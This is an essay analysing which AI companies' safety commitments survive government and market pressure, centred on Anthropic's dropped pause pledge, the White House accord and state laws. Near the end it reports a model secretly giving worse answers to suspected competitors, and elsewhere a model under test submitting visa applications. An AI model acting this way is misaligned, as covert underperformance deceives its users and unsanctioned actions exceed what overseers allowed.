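Anthropic also continued its public advocacy. On 4 June, three days after the draft filing, its research institute argued that the world should keep the option to slow or pause frontier AI development. The blog post *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* rejects the charge of hypocrisy, because one of Anthropic's safety positions had already hurt the company that spring. In a statement on its donation to the political group Public First Action, Anthropic called for governments to be able to block models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. Its *Public Benefit Report* (2026) lists safety "backstopped by law" as one of its goals. In July, according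 to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), the company was still more willing than OpenAI to be openly confrontational, although Amodei had just published a post to calm a dispute over freely downloadable models. In September, Anthropic joined other developers in a voluntary accord with the White House. Its tone softened at times but its positions mostly stayed the same, although outsiders cannot observe any criticisms it decided not to publish.

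Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, and competition is the best-supported cause. The company gave it as a reason, critics had seen the policy loosening earlier, and Anthropic still gives the same reason in its prospectus. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it cannot use AI to speed up its own research. There is also some evidence, again from the company's own account, that the political climate contributed, but as a general discouragement rather than a demand. The only evidence that Anthropic dropped the pledge as a concession to the Pentagon is a shared date.

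The listing itself may have contributed to Anthropic's decision to drop the pledge, through ordinary commercial pressure. Anthropic submitted its draft prospectus 97 days afterwards, and companies take months to prepare such documents. Investors would have disliked a promise that could oblige the company to stop training new models. No document or witness has connected the listing to the decision, so this is a guess, but I think it is a more likely cause than the Pentagon.

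Now that Anthropic trades on Nasdaq, officials can also hurt it through its share price, as Chinese regulators did with Alibaba. At a value of $1.5 trillion, a one-day fall of 13% like Alibaba's would cost Anthropic's shareholders, including its employees, about $195 billion. A court might later rule that the announcement behind the fall was unlawful, as the district court did with the Pentagon's actions, but people who had already sold would not get their money back.

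## Which safety commitments hold under government pressure

Anthropic kept its limits on military use through nine months of conflict with the federal government but dropped its pledge to pause. Officials disliked both positions, so government pressure alone can't explain why the company kept only one. Rivals and investors also push companies to abandon safety commitments, often the same ones that officials oppose.

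### What Washington wants, ignores and opposes

| The federal government's attitude | Commitments | Evidence of the attitude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wants | Security, outside audit, early access to new models | An order in June 2026 and an accord in September ask for them |
| Ignores | Public risk reports, dated safety goals, an anonymous channel for staff complaints | Officials are not known to have asked for them or attacked them |
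| Opposes | Refusing some customers, pausing, lobbying for stricter regulation | The Pentagon's label and the White House's attacks on Anthropic |

Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) describes the June order, which invites companies to give national security agencies a pre-release look at the models that are best at hacking. The order gives the government no power to block a launch. The details are confidential, so outsiders can't check whether a company keeps a promise of early access or what it gets in return. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) objected to the secrecy in a letter to Trump.

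Pausing's place in the bottom row is an inference, since no official is known to have told a company not to pause. But Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the White House's terms for the industry as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

### Why opposed commitments should go first

A company will usually keep a voluntary commitment as long as keeping it is worth more than dropping it. A commitment earns trust from customers and staff but takes time and money. The government can reward a commitment it likes with contracts and goodwill, or punish one it opposes with investigations and lost sales. If two commitments are otherwise equally valuable, the one the government opposes will become unprofitable first.

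Suppose (all the figures are invented) that keeping any of the commitments brings a company $1 billion in trust. It costs $0.7 billion in a calm market and $1.4 billion in a close race, when delay hands customers to rivals. The government's favour or hostility is worth $0.5 billion either way. The table gives the net value of keeping each kind of commitment, in billions of dollars:

| Commitment | Calm market, no state pressure | Calm market, state pressure | Close race, no state pressure | Close race, state pressure |
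| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wanted | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| Ignored | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Opposed | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.9 |

A company drops any safety commitment whose net value to it is negative. Government pressure alone removes only the commitments officials oppose, whereas a race between companies removes expensive ones whether or not officials like them. A promise to pause development is probably the most expensive commitment a frontier lab can make, so labs would tend to drop it first even if the government had no opinion.

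The argument would be wrong if companies dropped audits or security while they kept refusing customers, or if companies that no official had threatened gave up commitments the government opposes just as quickly as threatened companies did. It also assumes that defying the government hurts a company more than it helps, which may not be true when the fight is public.

Anthropic's record fits the argument badly. It kept two commitments that officials opposed, its limits on military use and its lobbying, but weakened one that they presumably favour. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, note that the old policy promised stronger security as models improved. The new policy only recommends, for the whole industry, the standard that would stop a foreign state from stealing a model. The cost of the security, not state pressure, explains that change.

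The refusal may even have helped Anthropic financially. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that customers reward safety they can see, such as a public fight with the Pentagon, but can't reward restraint in a training decision. Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February 2026 to $965 billion in May. Its revenue was growing very fast at the time, so the fight may have contributed little to the increase, but it clearly didn't drive investors away.

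Anthropic is only one company, and it resisted government pressure more than most. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) reports that eight leading AI companies agreed in May to put their systems on the Pentagon's classified networks. The Pentagon could therefore do without a supplier that refused, which limited the effect of refusing.

### Separating the state from the market

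Dates can help separate the two kinds of pressure. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, SaferAI, an independent group that rates how well AI companies manage risk, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024, before Trump won the election. The cut followed a new version of the company's policy that replaced numerical limits with looser ones. The score fell again, to 1.7, a year later, four months before the clash over military use. Similarly, Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The government had no known part in dismissing those warnings.

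Listing adds pressure from shareholders. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* predicts difficult earnings calls if OpenAI releases a more powerful chatbot first and analysts decide Anthropic is too cautious. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that some investors may pay less for the shares because the company is a public benefit corporation.

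The bills for computing continue during a pause. Sharma advises boards to work out in advance what a 90-day delay would cost. Anthropic has committed more than $100 billion over ten years to Amazon's cloud and chips. If it spends that evenly, 90 days come to at least

$100bn ÷ 10 × 90/365 ≈ $2.5bn

for one supplier. Anthropic could use much of that capacity to serve existing customers, so a pause in training would waste only part of the sum. But no official would have to say anything for its finance department to oppose the pause.

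### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (the White House now lists the last as SpaceX). The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models for four layers of control:

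- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and keep it from hacking other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

These are mostly things the government wants. None of the layers requires a company to hold back a model or refuse a customer, and neither does the Chinese industry alliance's 2024 pledge. The duty to fix problems could still delay a release if an auditor found a serious problem.

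The accord had no deadlines at first. In December the companies agreed on some with the government's AI task force, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | Each company has agreed to |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, hire an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for technical controls |
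| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls, and try to have independent directors meet to check compliance |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the board meeting is only an aim. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). That gives it until about 12 February 2027, so the companies are due to set their standards before the government finishes its study.

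Good auditors may also be hard to find. Williams and Freund report that when Anthropic rewrote its policy in early 2026, it thought no well-established organisations existed to do broad outside reviews.

The accord prescribes no penalty for companies that miss a date and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that companies remain free to decide how much oversight they receive. Amodei called the accord "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility.

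The government could still punish a company under the federal ban on deceptive business practices, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. When the Biden White House obtained similar pledges in 2023, the law firm Kelley Drye argued in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary* that the FTC could enforce them, because a company that advertises a safeguard it doesn't have is deceiving its customers. Holland & Knight (2026) finds that the FTC has cut back on cases about what AI products can do, but still pursues companies that make false claims about those products.

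*Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the FTC's chairman also helps lead the task force. One official therefore has a say both in what the accord requires and in who gets sued for breaking it. The task force's first action was to tell labs to report incidents, after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to Gold's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026). Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) quotes the warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". A company in favour could probably miss a deadline without much trouble, but one out of favour could not count on that.

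If all six companies hire auditors on time, that will be weak evidence that companies keep commitments they make with a government, because hiring an auditor costs them little. A better test will come when an auditor finds a serious fault in a model that is about to go on sale.

### State laws that turn promises into duties

Several states have begun to require companies to keep safety policies that used to be voluntary. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of advanced models to publish risk assessments and safety disclosures and to report incidents, according to Center Forward (2026). It also protects employees who speak out. New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later and will require the largest developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" a safety framework, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Illinois has passed a similar law, according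 to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

These laws bind a company to a framework that it largely writes itself, so they protect a promise only while it stays in that framework. California's SB 53 lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version with its reasons. SB 53 did not stop Anthropic from dropping its pause pledge less than eight weeks after the law took effect. Anthropic also keeps a separate compliance framework for its legal duties, so the law may not cover promises in its voluntary policy at all.

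The RAISE Act's fines are small relative to Anthropic's revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives the final cap as $1 million per violation, whereas earlier versions began at $10 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. Only New York's attorney general can sue under the act, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*.

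Washington can also override state law, which matters more than the fines if the pressure is federal. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June 2026 draft bill from a Republican and a Democrat in the House. The bill would suspend state laws on AI development for three years and have the government order twice-yearly audits of four frontier labs, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). It would thus write audits, a commitment the government wants, into law while suspending the state laws that protect the other commitments.

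In July, the FTC proposed a policy statement suggesting that federal law already overrides some state AI laws (Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026)). The International Center for Law & Economics replied that courts have never read the FTC's powers so broadly and that, as far as it knew, companies could obey every state AI law and still comply with federal law. If that is right, the state laws are fairly safe until Congress acts.

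### Lawsuits by shareholders

A listed company that lies about safety can owe its shareholders a great deal. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in an offering can sue if the registration statement was false on an important point, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. They can recover roughly what they lost below the offering price. Suppose that a false safety claim in Anthropic's prospectus came to light and the shares fell to 10% below the $83 offering price (an invented fall). If every share sold in the offering qualified, the claims would come to

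1.127bn × $8.30 ≈ $9.4bn,

more than 9,000 times New York's maximum fine for one violation. For later statements the plaintiffs must show that the company knew it was misleading them or was reckless. Such cases do happen. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle the SEC's charges that it had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX, and Didi set aside $740 million over the warnings it allegedly hid.

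But these laws punish false statements, so a company can avoid liability by promising less. Anthropic describes the goals in its new safety roadmap as "no hard commitments", so missing one would hardly mislead anyone. A company can also drop a promise openly, and if its share price rises on the news, shareholders have no loss to sue over. The laws deter false safety claims fairly well, but they also give lawyers a reason to keep those claims vague.

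### Trusts and special votes

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and its founders' special share make it hard for shareholders to force a change of policy. The Trust has gained some powers since Anthropic dropped its pause pledge. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that a later version of the policy lets the Trust demand outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. These powers apply to existing models, and Anthropic's management and board still decide whether to train the next one. OpenAI's safety committee is at least as strong as the Trust on paper. Two attorneys general wrote the committee's power to halt a release into an agreement.

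These arrangements don't keep the government out. Special votes may even make a company easier to press, because officials need to persuade only the few people who hold them. Jack Ma's control of Ant protected him from other shareholders but also made him the obvious person for officials to summon. At Yandex, the Russian state got its allies onto the board of the foundation that held the veto. No American official is known to have approached Anthropic's trustees about a vote.

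### Courts and official retaliation

American law forbids officials to punish a company for its opinions, even indirectly. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that had intimidated distributors into dropping certain books without banning any. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), it allowed the National Rifle Association, a gun lobby, to pursue a claim that a New York regulator had pressured insurers to cut ties with it because of its views. Both cases concern pressure similar to informal guidance, but a Chinese company has no comparable protection when the CSRC gives such guidance to its bank.

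This law helped Anthropic about a month after the government acted against the company. In late March 2026, Judge Rita Lin blocked the supply-chain label and the orders to stop using Anthropic's products, finding that they were probably retaliation for its speech. A parallel designation stayed in place, and the dispute over the label is still in the courts.

Courts help least when a company gives in to government pressure. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court threw out a claim that officials had made social media companies remove posts, because the people suing couldn't show that the companies had acted because of the officials rather than their own policies. If a frontier lab quietly dropped a commitment after a phone call from an official, the cause would be similarly hard to prove, and the lab would have little wish to sue. Judges also defer to the government on national security,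 which it cited in June when it barred foreigners from two Anthropic models.

### More than one source of money

A company that can raise money elsewhere loses less if officials block its listing. OpenAI put off its listing in September 2026 while it sought at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Basu. That would cost its owners only

30 ÷ 1,400 ≈ 2%

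of the company. OpenAI can therefore afford to wait, and a threat to delay its listing would carry little weight.

Private investors have their own interests, though, and many of those who fund frontier labs are the large technology companies that supply the labs' computing power. Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor, and its chief executive took the report of a security flaw in Anthropic's models to the White House in June, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. The Commerce Department's order followed. Amazon may have had good reasons for the warning, but an investor that answers to the same government, and sells to it, gives a lab little protection from that government's pressure.

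### Promises made together

Anthropic dropped its pledge, arguing that a lab that stops alone loses ground to rivals. A promise that all the rivals make removes that disadvantage. Williams and Freund accept the argument and conclude that Anthropic should push harder for regulation. They also welcome Anthropic's smaller promise to try to match any rival's better safeguard if it can do so at a similar cost. If several labs promised this, one lab's improvement would spread to the others.

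Rival labs jointly proposed a common system of standards to the G7 governments, and later agreed in the White House accord to meet regularly about safety standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) urges the governments to accept the proposal, provided that they and civil society groups help write the standards and someone can enforce them.

A joint promise is fragile without enforcement. If each of six companies has a 90% chance of keeping a costly promise for a year, and they decide independently (both assumptions are invented), the chance that all six keep it is

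0.9⁶ ≈ 53%.

If companies promise to slow down together and the promise lapses as soon as one of them breaks it, it has only slightly more than a 50% chance of lasting the year. Such an agreement between competitors might also break antitrust law, which the FTC helps enforce, so the companies would probably need the government's permission to make the promises it likes least.

### Whether governments should be able to override companies

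Several writers argue that companies should not have the final say through their own commitments. In *The empty national AI policy framework*, Wheeler asks whether the people who control AI will write its rules, or democratic institutions that answer to the public. Voters can remove a president but not Amodei or Altman. Company rules can also be bad. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June with a safeguard that made the model secretly give worse answers if it judged that somebody was using it to build a rival's system. Researchers found this in the documentation, and Anthropic made the safeguard visible and apologised about a day later.

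Security Boulevard's *AI Governance by Terms of Service Is Not Governance at All* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that company promises are weak because, without binding law, ethical limits are optional and give way to competition. The Pentagon's case against Anthropic rested on the same democratic principle.

Opponents point to how officials use such power. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* supports federal rules on cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, but warns that these rules will mean little if the executive can still use export controls as a "kill switch", as it did with Anthropic's two models. From the other side of politics, Furchtgott-Roth and Arner complained in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Artificial Regulation* that the Biden administration's "voluntary" pledges were not voluntary, because companies had reasons to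 fear refusing.

Both camps want elected lawmakers to write the rules, so they disagree less than they seem to. The democratic argument is strong for a power that Congress has granted, with a published test and a right of appeal, but much weaker for a letter that cites secret reasons, because voters can't judge a decision without knowing the reasons for it. One bipartisan bill would at least put the power in a statute, letting the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

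That bill is about stopping a dangerous system, but the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to stop refusing certain uses. If an official wrongly shuts down a safe model, its owner loses money and its users lose a service. Wrongly forcing a company to remove a safeguard may put other people at risk. Congress could still require AI companies to accept every lawful military use. Anthropic would then have a law to obey or challenge in court, which it did not have when the Pentagon labelled it a security risk.
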